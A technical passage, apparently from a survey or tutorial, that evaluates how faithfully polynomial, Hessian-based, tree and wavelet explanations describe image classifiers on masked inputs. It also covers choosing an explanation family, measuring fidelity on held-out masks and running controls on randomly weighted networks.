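When the polynomial is fitted to probabilities, R² is 0.85 at order 1, and the predictions for the full and blank images fall outside the range 0 to 1. Adding pairs leaves R² at 0.85 because swapping the visible and hidden regions turns a probability p into 1 − p, which makes every pair's Fourier coefficient zero. Only the three-way term brings R² to 1. Someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude that the three regions interact in a way that no two of them do, although their evidence is additive before it is converted to a probability.

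The mismatch grows as the network becomes more confident. With logits a tenth as large, the curve is almost straight over the range in use, and the order-1 R² on probabilities is above 0.999. With logits ten times as large, the probability is practically 0 or 1, and R² falls to 0.75. All three networks are perfectly additive on logits, so a more confident network can look less additive when tested on probabilities. This complicates comparisons such as the one between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101.

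A low-order polynomial sometimes fits probabilities better than logits. For example, if the probability rises in equal steps, from 0.02 through 0.34 and 0.66 to 0.98, an order-1 polynomial fits the probabilities exactly but has an R² of 0.95 on the logits.

In the first example, fitting the logits and then converting the polynomial's predictions into probabilities gives exact probabilities from four coefficients. With a real network, measuring the error again after the conversion is worthwhile. An R² of 0.95 on logits with a standard deviation of 3 leaves a typical logit error of 0.67, which shifts a probability near 0.5 by about 0.16 but has a negligible effect on a probability of 0.999.

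With more than two classes, "logit" can refer to two different outputs. Jain and colleagues fitted LIME to the raw logit of the predicted class, while Deng and colleagues used the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in their study of interactions. For class c, the log-odds equal

z_c − log Σ exp(z_j),

where z_c is the raw logit and the sum runs over all the other classes. Even if every raw logit is additive, the second term usually is not. It also brings the other classes into the explanation. When black squares raise the "maze" logit, the log-odds and the probability of "beagle" both fall, even if the raw "beagle" logit does not change. A polynomial fitted to the raw logit would then show no effect of the squares, although they may have changed the network's answer.

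## Polynomials in pixel values

A polynomial can also use pixel values as variables, instead of switches for regions. It can describe changes that no mask produces, such as a sepia tint. If the fill-in is fixed, though, a pixel polynomial fits the network on masked images no better than the best mask polynomial of the same order. Each pixel of a masked image is then a constant plus a multiple of one switch, so a pixel polynomial of order d becomes a mask polynomial of order at most d.

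The main obstacle is the number of coefficients. A 224×224-pixel colour image has 150,528 inputs, one per pixel and colour channel, which form about 11.3 billion pairs. At four bytes each, the pair coefficients would fill 45 gigabytes for one photograph and one class. Each input also adds a squared term, because a pixel value, unlike a binary variable, doesn't generally equal its own square. Running a network enough times to fit so many coefficients one by one is infeasible, so most methods use derivatives.

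### Why the second-order term vanishes

The standard way to turn derivatives into a polynomial is a Taylor expansion. If x₀ is the photograph and δ is a change to its pixels, the expansion to order 2 is

f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g lists the slope of the output f with respect to each input, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives. Its entry for inputs i and j is the rate at which the slope for i changes as j changes, so two different inputs interact if their entry is non-zero.

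For the logits of a ReLU network, H is zero almost everywhere. As long as a change to the pixels doesn't switch any ReLU unit on or off, or change which value a max-pooling unit selects, the logit is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. The network divides the space of possible images into pieces and is linear on each, so a Taylor polynomial of order 2 or higher is the same as the first-order one. All the nonlinearity is at the boundaries between pieces, and derivatives at a single photograph don't measure it.

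### Curvature from the softmax

Class probabilities and the training loss do curve, because softmax is a smooth function. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive the exact Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability of the labelled class:

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

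Here p lists the class probabilities, and each column of W is the gradient of one logit. The formula uses no second derivatives of the network, so the Hessian of the loss contains no more information about how the network combines pixels than the logits' linear approximations do. Even a network whose logits are weighted sums of pixels would have non-zero Hessian entries for most pairs of pixels.

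Singla and colleagues then ask whether this curvature changes the explanation. Their importance map is the change to the pixels that most increases the estimated loss, with a penalty on large changes. The first-order map estimates the loss from g alone, and the second-order map uses both g and H. They prove that the two maps become almost parallel when the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes, assuming that the other classes share the remaining probability equally. At high confidence, H is close to

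Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − w₁)(wᵢ − w₁)ᵀ,

where w₁ is the gradient of the predicted class's logit and the sum runs over the rival classes. Every term contains w₁, so with many rivals this shared direction dominates both H and g.

Singla and colleagues leave the case of few classes open. With two classes, H is p₁p₂(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ and the gradient is −p₂(w₁ − w₂), so the first- and second-order maps have the same direction at any confidence. The maps can differ only if at least two rival classes have different gradients. For ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps were nearly the same when the network was confident and often very different when it was not. They conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful at low confidence, but they don't test its predictions.

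Two maps can be parallel even if one polynomial is much more accurate. In a two-class network at even odds, the loss is 0.69. If the difference between the logits moves by 2 against the correct class, the loss rises to 2.13. The order-1 expansion predicts 1.69 and the order-2 expansion predicts 2.19. But if the logits are linear over that range, putting their tangents through the softmax gives the exact loss, 2.13, without second derivatives.

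### Fitting across a kink

A polynomial fitted to outputs on both sides of a boundary can capture nonlinearity that the tangent misses. A simple example is |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the sum of two ReLU units, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Approximation to \|x\| | Formula | R² | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor at x = 0.5, any order from 1 up | x | −7 | 2 |
| Least squares, order 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
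| Least squares, order 2 | (3 + 15x²)/16 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Least squares, order 4 | (15 + 210x² − 105x⁴)/128 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The tangent to |x| at a positive x is exact for all positive x but has the wrong slope for negative x. Moving the point of expansion doesn't help, because a tangent at a negative x has the opposite problem and there is no tangent at 0. The best quadratic reaches an R² of 0.94, even though the second derivative of |x| is zero everywhere except at the kink.

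The worst-case error is harder to reduce. The quadratic that minimizes it is x² + 1/8, which is off by at most 1/8. For higher orders d, the smallest possible worst-case error is about 0.28/d, a classical result of approximation theory, so reducing it to 0.01 takes an order of about 28. A deep network has many kinks in many directions, so the R² of 0.94 for a single kink does not predict how well a quadratic would fit the network.

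### Averaging derivatives over nearby images

Derivatives can also provide a least-squares fit if one averages them over many slightly altered copies of the photograph. Suppose the change to each input follows a bell curve with variance σ². Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, states that

average of δ·f(x₀ + δ)/σ² = average of the gradient at x₀ + δ.

The left side is the slope of the least-squares line. SmoothGrad, a popular method, averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner heat map. These averages are therefore also the slopes of the best order-1 polynomial for that noise.

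*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) extends this to order 2. It multiplies each noise vector by the gradient at the noisy image and averages the products, which gives the Hessian of the network's noise-averaged output. This Hessian can be nonzero for a ReLU network because the products capture how the gradient changes across a kink. The table shows the paper's mean squared errors for the predicted class's logit in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, over all changes up to a given distance from the image.

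| Polynomial | Distance 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Averaged gradient and Hessian | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

At distance 1, averaging the gradient cuts the error by a factor of ten, and adding the Hessian cuts it by another factor of four. R² is unknown because the comparison doesn't include the variance of the logit. The changes to the image are also much smaller than those made by hiding part of it. A distance of 1 spread over CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs is typically 0.018 per input, which is less than five of the 255 brightness steps if inputs run from 0 to 1.

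In another test, Torop and colleagues used each polynomial to choose the image change of a given size that should most reduce the predicted class's probability. At size 0.3, 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images kept their predicted class with the tangent, 27.5% with the averaged gradient, and 26.5% with the Hessian added. At size 1, adding the Hessian made the changes less effective: 4.5% of images kept their class, compared with none without it. Nearly all the benefit in this test came from averaging. The Hessian is also impractical to store for larger images, as Torop and colleagues acknowledge, because it has about 10¹⁰ entries for an ImageNet photograph.

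### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, smooth the network itself. Their method, Integrated Hessians, replaces each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus,

log(1 + e^(βx))/β,

and needs no retraining. SoftPlus has a rounded bend instead of a kink and approaches ReLU as β grows. The method then applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application credits each input with its change from a baseline image x′, times its average slope along the straight path from x′ to the photograph x. Each credit is itself a function of the pixels, so the second application can divide it among the inputs. For two different inputs i and j, the result is

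Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ st · Hᵢⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt,

with s and t running from 0 to 1. All the Γ values, including those with i = j, add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Following a path helps when the network is flat near the input. Janizek and colleagues describe a network that returns a high score when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both on, the score returns to its baseline value and the Hessian at that input is zero. Integrated Gradients gives both inputs the same credits as when both are off, but Integrated Hessians detects the negative interaction between them.

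However, the Γ values aren't the coefficients of a polynomial that fits f. If f = x₁x₂, the baseline is zero and both inputs equal 1, all four values are 1/4. Half of the interaction is therefore attributed to the two inputs separately, although neither has any effect alone. The values add up to the right total for the photograph but need not be accurate for other inputs, which is consistent with the very large error of Integrated Hessians in the ImageNet masking tests by Zhang and colleagues.

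The amount of smoothing also matters. Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of path points needed for a one-layer network. The bound grows as β², so following the original ReLU closely may take more computation. Smoothing every unit separately can also distort the interactions. Torop and colleagues trained a small network to output a multiple of x₁x₂, where the multiplier was 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the signs of the inputs. The average interaction around the origin is 2.5. Their own estimate was close to 2.5 at almost every noise level, while the SoftPlus network's Hessian matched that average only in a narrow range of β.

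Janizek and colleagues timed their method on networks with up to 500 inputs, where it scaled better than most of its competitors. A 224×224-pixel colour image has 300 times as many inputs as the largest of these networks, and 90,000 times as many pairs of inputs.

### Smooth maps and faithful maps

Gradient maps of ReLU networks look grainy, and many explanation methods smooth them. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure how much smoothing reduces faithfulness to the network. They measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their strength. Grainier maps have a higher expected frequency. They argue that a smoothed map implicitly describes a smoother function than the network, and they define the explanation gap as the squared distance between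 that function's gradients and the network's. Because the smoother function is rarely available, they estimate the gap by the difference in expected frequency between the smoothed map and the raw gradient.

The table gives their results for two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. One uses ReLU and the other uses SoftPlus with β = 0.9 from the start of training. All values are multiplied by 10,000. Grad-CAM makes coarse heat maps from a late convolutional layer.

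| Map | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | SoftPlus: frequency | SoftPlus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The SoftPlus network's raw gradient is smoother than any map of the ReLU network, and its gap is zero. This helps someone who has yet to train a network, but it doesn't explain an existing ReLU network. On a pretrained ImageNet ResNet-50, the gap was 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.130 for Grad-CAM, compared with a frequency of 0.263 for the raw gradient.

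The raw gradient always has a gap of zero because the measure uses it as the reference. This is reasonable if "faithful" means matching the slope at one exact image, but the gap is a poor guide to fidelity over a set of images, where the ranking can reverse. In the CIFAR-10 test by Torop and colleagues, the averaged gradient predicted the logit far better than the tangent at every distance. Similarly, the tangent to |x| has a gap of zero but an R² of −7. The estimated gap is also a weak check on the map, because turning a map upside down leaves its expected frequency unchanged. A map that highlights the wrong end of the photograph can therefore have a gap of zero.

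### Finding groups of pixels with the Hessian

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use second derivatives only to decide which pixels belong together. Their method never needs the full table of 11 billion pairs, because it computes one row of the Hessian at a time:

1. Divide the photograph into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network.
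2. In one region, start from the input with the highest Integrated Gradients score and compute its row of the Hessian, using a smooth substitute for ReLU.
3. Add the inputs whose entries exceed a threshold, and repeat from those inputs until the set has up to 2,000 members (3,000 for bird photographs).
4. Build sets from other regions in the same way, up to five in total.
5. Score each set by how steeply the class logit changes when its members move together from a baseline towards the photograph, adding up the results for random subsets of the set.

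Step 3 keeps only positive entries. Two inputs that provide redundant evidence, as under max pooling, have a negative entry, so H-Sets can miss the redundancy that is common in photographs. Step 5 uses the absolute value of the slope, so a set that lowers the class score can look the same as one that raises it. The scores therefore rank groups of pixels but don't form a polynomial that predicts the output.

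The main test gradually replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and measures how far the network's output drops, where a larger drop is better. MoXI, one of the competing methods, builds a group by repeatedly adding the patch that raises the network's confidence most. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and does not look for interactions.

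| ImageNet network | H-Sets | Integrated Gradients | MoXI | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| ResNet101 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

H-Sets had the highest score on every network in the paper's main comparison, which does not include DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT scored higher than H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks but lower on all four networks trained on bird photographs.

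Another of their tests is closer to fidelity over masks. It replaces random sets of pixels with baseline values and correlates the change in the logit with those pixels' scores. On ImageNet, the correlation for H-Sets was 0.25 (about 6% of the variance) on ResNet101 and between 0.01 and 0.03 on the other three networks. Most competing methods also had correlations close to zero.

H-Sets takes 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with well under a second for Integrated Gradients, and Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet adapted it to vision transformers. It's also unclear how much the Hessian contributes. On MobileNetV3, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 kept the removal score between 0.37 and 0.41, and sets of 250 inputs scored higher than sets of 2,000. Choosing the starting inputs at random lowered the score on every network. All of these variations still use second derivatives to select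 the pixels, so we cannot use them to separate the Hessian's contribution from that of Integrated Gradients and the segmentation. Mehrotra and colleagues also ran the first- and second-order methods of Singla and colleagues on the same removal test. The two methods' scores were equal to two decimal places on all eight combinations of network and dataset, as the theory would predict if the network was confident on most of these correctly classified images.

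## Choosing an explanation family in advance

People usually pick an explanation method first and check its fidelity afterwards, if at all. A better procedure is to settle on the question, estimate how much variance a low-order polynomial could capture, compare several explanation families on masks not used for fitting, and decline to explain if none matches the classifier closely enough. Estimating the variance requires sampling only when a photograph has too many regions to evaluate every mask.

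### The question decides the masks

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explanation methods all solve the same problem. Each searches a simple family of functions for the g with the smallest average loss against the model f over altered copies of one input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the loss compares.

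| Method | Altered inputs | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | masks, with more weight near the full image | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | masks with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | masks for one region at a time | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the image plus random noise | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | the image scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradients |

Their no-free-lunch theorem follows from this. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any member of the family achieves over all inputs. Then every explanation from the family, however accurate on its own set of inputs, has a loss of at least d on some other set of inputs. The proof builds that other set around the input where the explanation's loss is highest.

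For the classifier that needs all four regions, d is 0.375 if the loss is absolute error. An order-1 polynomial that is exact on lightly masked images must therefore be wrong by at least 0.375 on some other mask.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the worst input, so one polynomial could still have a small average error over many different sets of masks. Also, d is zero whenever f belongs to the family. Han and colleagues tested the idea on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home loans. The choice of test largely determined which method did best. Methods based on hiding features did best when the test hid features, and SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when it added noise.

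One recommendation is to choose a method that recovers the classifier f exactly whenever f belongs to the explanation family. On masks, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion all do this for additive functions, so the user has to choose between them based on the question being asked. To learn how much the lawn matters on average, the user can sample masks uniformly. Masks that hide only one or two regions are better for finding out what would happen if the dog's head disappeared.

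The fill-in and the output have to be fixed at the same time. In an example from *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), the convolutional network Inception v3 assigned a probability of 83% to "Eskimo dog" for a photograph cut into 11 segments. With only the most important segment visible and the rest filled with their average colours, the probability was 77%. With the rest black, it was 9%, and the network gave a higher probability to "Siberian husky".

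Using only a few masks makes a perfect fit easier but the explanation less certain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to state the questions an explanation should answer, the family it comes from and the measure of error. It also notes that if some explanation is exact, removing questions cannot reduce the number of exact explanations and may increase it. For example, five masks cannot determine the 11 coefficients of an order-2 polynomial in four regions, so many polynomials that contradict each other fit them perfectly.

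### Testing the order with pairs of masks

One can estimate how the variance divides among orders without fitting any polynomial, by running the network on many pairs of masks and correlating its outputs on the first masks with its outputs on the second. The first mask in each pair is drawn uniformly at random, and the second is a copy in which each region is switched independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2.

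With regions coded as +1 and −1, the product of a region's two values averages (1 + ρ)/2 − (1 − ρ)/2 = ρ. The regions switch independently, so for a group of k regions the corresponding average is ρᵏ. Products of two different groups average to zero. The correlation between the outputs is therefore

ρw₁ + ρ²w₂ + ρ³w₃ + …,

where w_k is the share of the variance at order k. Adding the shares up to order d gives the R² of the best order-d polynomial. Theorists call the underlying average noise stability. It falls faster for high-order functions because a product of many regions is more likely to change sign when a few regions switch.

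| Function | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any additive function | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| The dog example | 0.45 | −0.39 | −0.74 |
| 1 if all four regions are visible, else 0 | 0.27 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Parity of four regions | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| A random score for each mask of 16 regions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At ρ = −1, the second mask is the complement of the first. Negative values of ρ are useful because they reverse the sign of the odd orders but not the even ones.

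A single correlation c at a positive ρ already limits the R² of the best order-d polynomial:

(c − ρᵈ⁺¹)/(ρ − ρᵈ⁺¹) ≤ R² ≤ c/ρᵈ.

The lower limit is for the case where all the captured variance is at order 1 and the rest is at order d + 1. The upper limit is for the case where all the captured variance is at order d and the rest is at orders too high to affect the correlation.

Several correlations together give much tighter limits. Subtracting the correlation at −0.5 from the one at 0.5 cancels the even orders and leaves w₁ + w₃/4 + w₅/16 + …. For the classifier that needs all four regions, this sum is 0.33, so w₁ cannot be larger than 0.33. A small linear program finds the other limits by searching for the largest and smallest R² that fit all the correlations. In a photograph with 16 superpixels, the limits for this classifier are:

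| Order | Limits from ρ = 0.5 | Limits from all three values | Actual R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 to 0.54 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.39 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.72 to 0.95 | 0.93 |

Four runs of the network provide one sample for all three correlations. The runs use a mask, a second mask correlated with it at ρ = 0.5, and the complements of both, because the second mask's complement has correlation ρ = −0.5 with the first mask.

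These limits assume exact correlations. With 500 sets of four masks (2,000 runs), the upper limit of 0.33 on w₁ has a standard error of about 0.06, and the corresponding limit on w₂ has one of about 0.11. Noise affects higher orders more because order k enters the correlation multiplied by ρᵏ, and dividing by this small number magnifies any error. A smaller ρ separates order 1 from the rest more cleanly but magnifies the noise, so at ρ = 0.1 an error of 0.03 in the correlation becomes an error of 0.3 in w₁. The linear program should therefore allow each correlation to vary by about two standard errors. A few thousand runs can be enough to rule out order 1 or 2, but not to distinguish order 5 from order 6.

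The test also gives no information about sparsity. A single Möbius term exactly describes a classifier that needs ten regions, but that classifier's correlation at ρ = 0.5 is 0.06, about the same as for four-region parity. A low correlation is a reason to abandon low-order polynomials and try other short explanations.

The formula also works for masks that keep each region at a rate other than one half. Each region then stays as it is with probability ρ, for ρ between 0 and 1, and is otherwise redrawn at the chosen rate. The orthogonal products for that rate now define the shares.

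### Comparing families on held-out masks

Each mask in the test is uniformly distributed, so the classifier's output on it can also be used to fit polynomials. Han and colleagues recommend dividing the altered inputs into training, validation and test sets, which, to their knowledge, LIME implementations did not do. The training masks are used to fit each candidate, the validation masks to choose the order and the penalty, and the test masks to measure the winner's R². A separate test set is necessary because the best of many candidates owes part of its validation score to luck. Masks from the same set of four have to stay together in the split. With 500 independent test masks, an R² near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

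A held-out comparison shows which family is best for the available number of masks, but a different family may be best with more masks. The next table shows the R² expected on new masks for the classifier that needs all four regions, in a photograph with 16 superpixels. It assumes ordinary least squares and the earlier p/(T − p) estimate of sampling error.

| Training masks | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
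|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

With 800 masks, someone would choose order 2 and might conclude that triples don't matter. The paired test helps to avoid this mistake by showing that order 2 can't exceed about 0.75 with any number of masks, while order 3 might reach 0.95, so collecting more masks is worthwhile.

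Refitting an explanation on different samples shows which coefficients to trust. Poyiadzi and colleagues did this for a small network with two inputs. At each neighbourhood size, they fitted 500 linear explanations, each to a different sample of 200 points, and measured how much each coefficient and the accuracy varied. If a region's coefficient keeps changing sign between refits, its sign is not reliable evidence of whether the region raises or lowers the classifier's output.

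Other families, such as lists of AND and OR terms, can be compared on the same held-out masks. But if two different lists fit equally well, those masks give no basis for choosing between them.

### Trees for redundant evidence

The photograph that Sokol and Flach used also shows why a tree may be better than an order-1 polynomial. LIME gave the two most important segments weights of 0.41 and 0.33. With only the first visible, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77%. The polynomial predicts that showing the second would raise this by 33 percentage points, but it rose by only four, to 81%. The two segments are largely redundant, at least with average-colour fill-in. A tree can represent this by splitting on the second segment only when the first is hidden.

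LIMEtree fits one regression tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so the same splits explain why the network gives one class a higher probability than another. It starts with a tree of depth 1 and increases the depth until the error reaches a level set by the user. This is close to choosing a fidelity threshold in advance, but the error is an average squared difference, not an R², so even an uninformative tree meets the threshold if the probabilities hardly vary.

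Sokol and Flach also describe a correction that gives the tree "perfect fidelity" for explanations read from its branches. For each leaf, LIMEtree finds the mask that hides the fewest segments, runs the network on it, and replaces the leaf's prediction with the network's output. The tree is then guaranteed to match the network on one mask per leaf, which for 11 segments and eight leaves is eight of 2,048 masks.

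The correction can make the other predictions much worse. Suppose a depth-2 tree splits on two of the four regions that a classifier needs. When both are visible, the average score is 0.25, and a tree with this value has an R² of 0.20 over uniform masks. LIMEtree would replace 0.25 with 1, the score of the full photograph, and R² would fall to −2.2. The corrected tree is suitable for questions about the masks it was corrected to match, but the original averages are safer for other masks. A user should measure the R² of whichever version they see.

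### Wavelets for images with many patches

Fitting even an order-1 polynomial takes many masks when an image has hundreds of patches. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, reduce the number by assuming that neighbouring patches often have similar weights. They cut an image into 256 patches and fit a lasso that combines individual patch weights with Haar wavelets, patterns that contrast one part of a square with another. A broad area of similar weights then needs fewer coefficients. They choose the lasso penalty separately for each image by cross-validation.

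Every combination of wavelets is still one weight per patch, so the explanation remains a polynomial of order 1. Adding wavelets therefore can't reduce the approximation error, although it can reduce the estimation error. The table gives the R² on held-out masks for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, after fitting the logit with only 127 masks per image.

| Terms available to the lasso | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
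|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 0.580 | 0.602 |
| Patches and wavelets with shuffled positions | 0.604 | 0.620 |
| Patches and wavelets | 0.612 | 0.627 |

Shuffling the wavelets' positions destroys their spatial meaning, but most of the gain in R² remains. The assumption about neighbouring patches therefore explains only about a quarter of the gain. Some of the rest may come from a term for the total number of visible patches, which shuffling does not change.

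These figures also directly measure order-1 fidelity on convolutional networks. A polynomial without interactions, fitted from very few masks, captured about 60% of the variance, and the best order-1 polynomial would capture more. But the masking favoured order-1 polynomials in two ways. The masks tend to hide neighbouring patches together, which makes many local interactions look like single-patch effects. Each hidden patch also keeps its average colour, so masking alters the image only mildly. With 1,023 masks, this fill-in gave an R² about 0.07 higher than plain grey did on both networks.

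For larger images, Danese and colleagues first search for important areas. They hide each of 16 squares in turn, divide the ones that most change the classifier's score into quarters, and repeat. They then use 127 random masks to rank the remaining areas. On tissue slides up to 110,848 pixels on a side, the method ran the classifier a median of 176 times. Its rankings separated tumour patches from nearby tissue with an average score of 0.949, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. This average measures agreement with pathologists' annotations, not fidelity to the classifier.

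Redundancy is a problem here too. If any one of several tumours is enough for a positive result, hiding one changes little, so the search may not look inside it. On 41 slides with several annotated tumours, the top-ranked 5% of tissue patches reached 52% of the tumours on average, compared with 14% to 39% for the other methods based on hiding regions. Some of the missed tumours may be ones the classifier ignores, but Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss redundant or interacting regions.

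Someone who has not yet trained a network can avoid part of the problem by choosing one that is additive by design, such as BagNet. BagNet scores small squares of the image, and those scores form a map without any fitting. But the map applies only to BagNet, not to a more accurate network that someone already uses.

### Setting a threshold and declining to explain

An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 0.32 standard deviations on each mask, which may be too large if the user wants to measure small effects. Suppose 16 regions contribute equally to the additive part of a score, so that hiding one changes the score by about half a standard deviation. If the missing 10% of the variance lies in four-region terms spread evenly over the image, the polynomial's typical error in predicting that change is also 0.32 standard deviations, about two thirds of the effect. With an R² of 0.99, the error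 is about a fifth of the effect.

A threshold of 0.9 may therefore be enough for ranking the regions by their average effects but too low for predicting what happens when one region is removed. For such predictions, it is better to set the threshold on the predicted changes, measured on pairs of test masks that differ in one region.

Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fixing some of the requirements and letting the others vary. A user might fix the accuracy and then see how the complexity of the explanation changes with the range of inputs it covers. A simple explanation of almost any network can meet the accuracy threshold if the range is small enough, but Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that such an explanation of a very small region would probably not be very useful. A user who narrows the range of masks to meet the threshold should check that an explanation covering only the remaining masks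 still answers the original question.

If no readable family reaches the threshold on the test masks, the honest course is to report that no explanation was found, along with the best R² that any family achieved. The share of photographs without an explanation also matters, because the explained photographs are the ones on which the network behaves most simply. If half of the photographs fail, a conclusion such as "this network mainly looks at the dog's head" applies only to the other half.

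### Faithful to the network, wrong about dogs

An explanation can be highly faithful to a network and still be wrong about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model captured 92% of the variance in the predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network captured 87% of the variance in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs captured 78%.

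Part of this result probably comes from a poorly fitted network. If all the figures describe one large sample, least squares implies that the gap between the two linear models, 11% of the variance, is network error that is linear in the inputs. The network's total error is only 13%, so ordinary linear regression could have corrected most of it. But a faithful explanation of any network also describes its mistakes, which is useful for finding them and misleading for someone who wants to learn what distinguishes a beagle.

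High fidelity doesn't show that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity because it did not correct for the large number of tests. As a control, the paper recommends running the whole explanation procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

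A polynomial can be perfectly faithful to an untrained network, as an order-1 polynomial is to any network made only of convolutions. Its high R² shows that it describes the network's outputs, but isn't evidence that training taught the network to recognise heads. Large, high-contrast superpixels may have large coefficients even in an untrained network, because hiding them changes more pixels. The control shows whether the head's coefficient is unusually large compared with those in random networks.

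Twenty random networks are enough to reach significance at the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. According to the paper, several kinds of control require no more computation than one run of the network. Controls for a masking explanation require more because each random network has to process all the masks. With 2,000 masks, twenty controls take 40,000 runs per photograph.

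*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls complete randomisation a low bar. Resetting only one block of layers, or using a partly trained copy of the network, is a narrower test of where or when the behaviour arose. Running the paired-mask test on the same networks can also show how much of the order comes from the architecture and how much from training.

### Reading hundreds of terms

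The families that reach a high R² may have too many terms to read. A full order-2 polynomial over 16 regions has 137 terms, and ProxySPEX kept about 200. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. Han and colleagues leave open what makes an explanation interpretable and say that answering this will take user studies.

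One option is to store the long polynomial on a computer and let the user query it. This is of little use for a question about one mask, because a single run of the network gives the exact answer. The polynomial is more useful for questions that would take many runs, such as which five regions to hide to lower the score most. The user can then check the answer by running the network with those regions hidden.

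When a person reads the explanation directly, its fidelity should be measured on the displayed terms alone. Suppose a polynomial of 137 terms has an R² of 0.85, but the screen shows only its ten largest terms, which have an R² of 0.50 on their own. The figure to compare with the threshold is then 0.50. With uniform masks and Fourier terms, the squared coefficients show directly how much fidelity a shorter display loses. Shortened lists of Möbius terms and pruned trees have to be evaluated again on the test masks, in the form the user will see.
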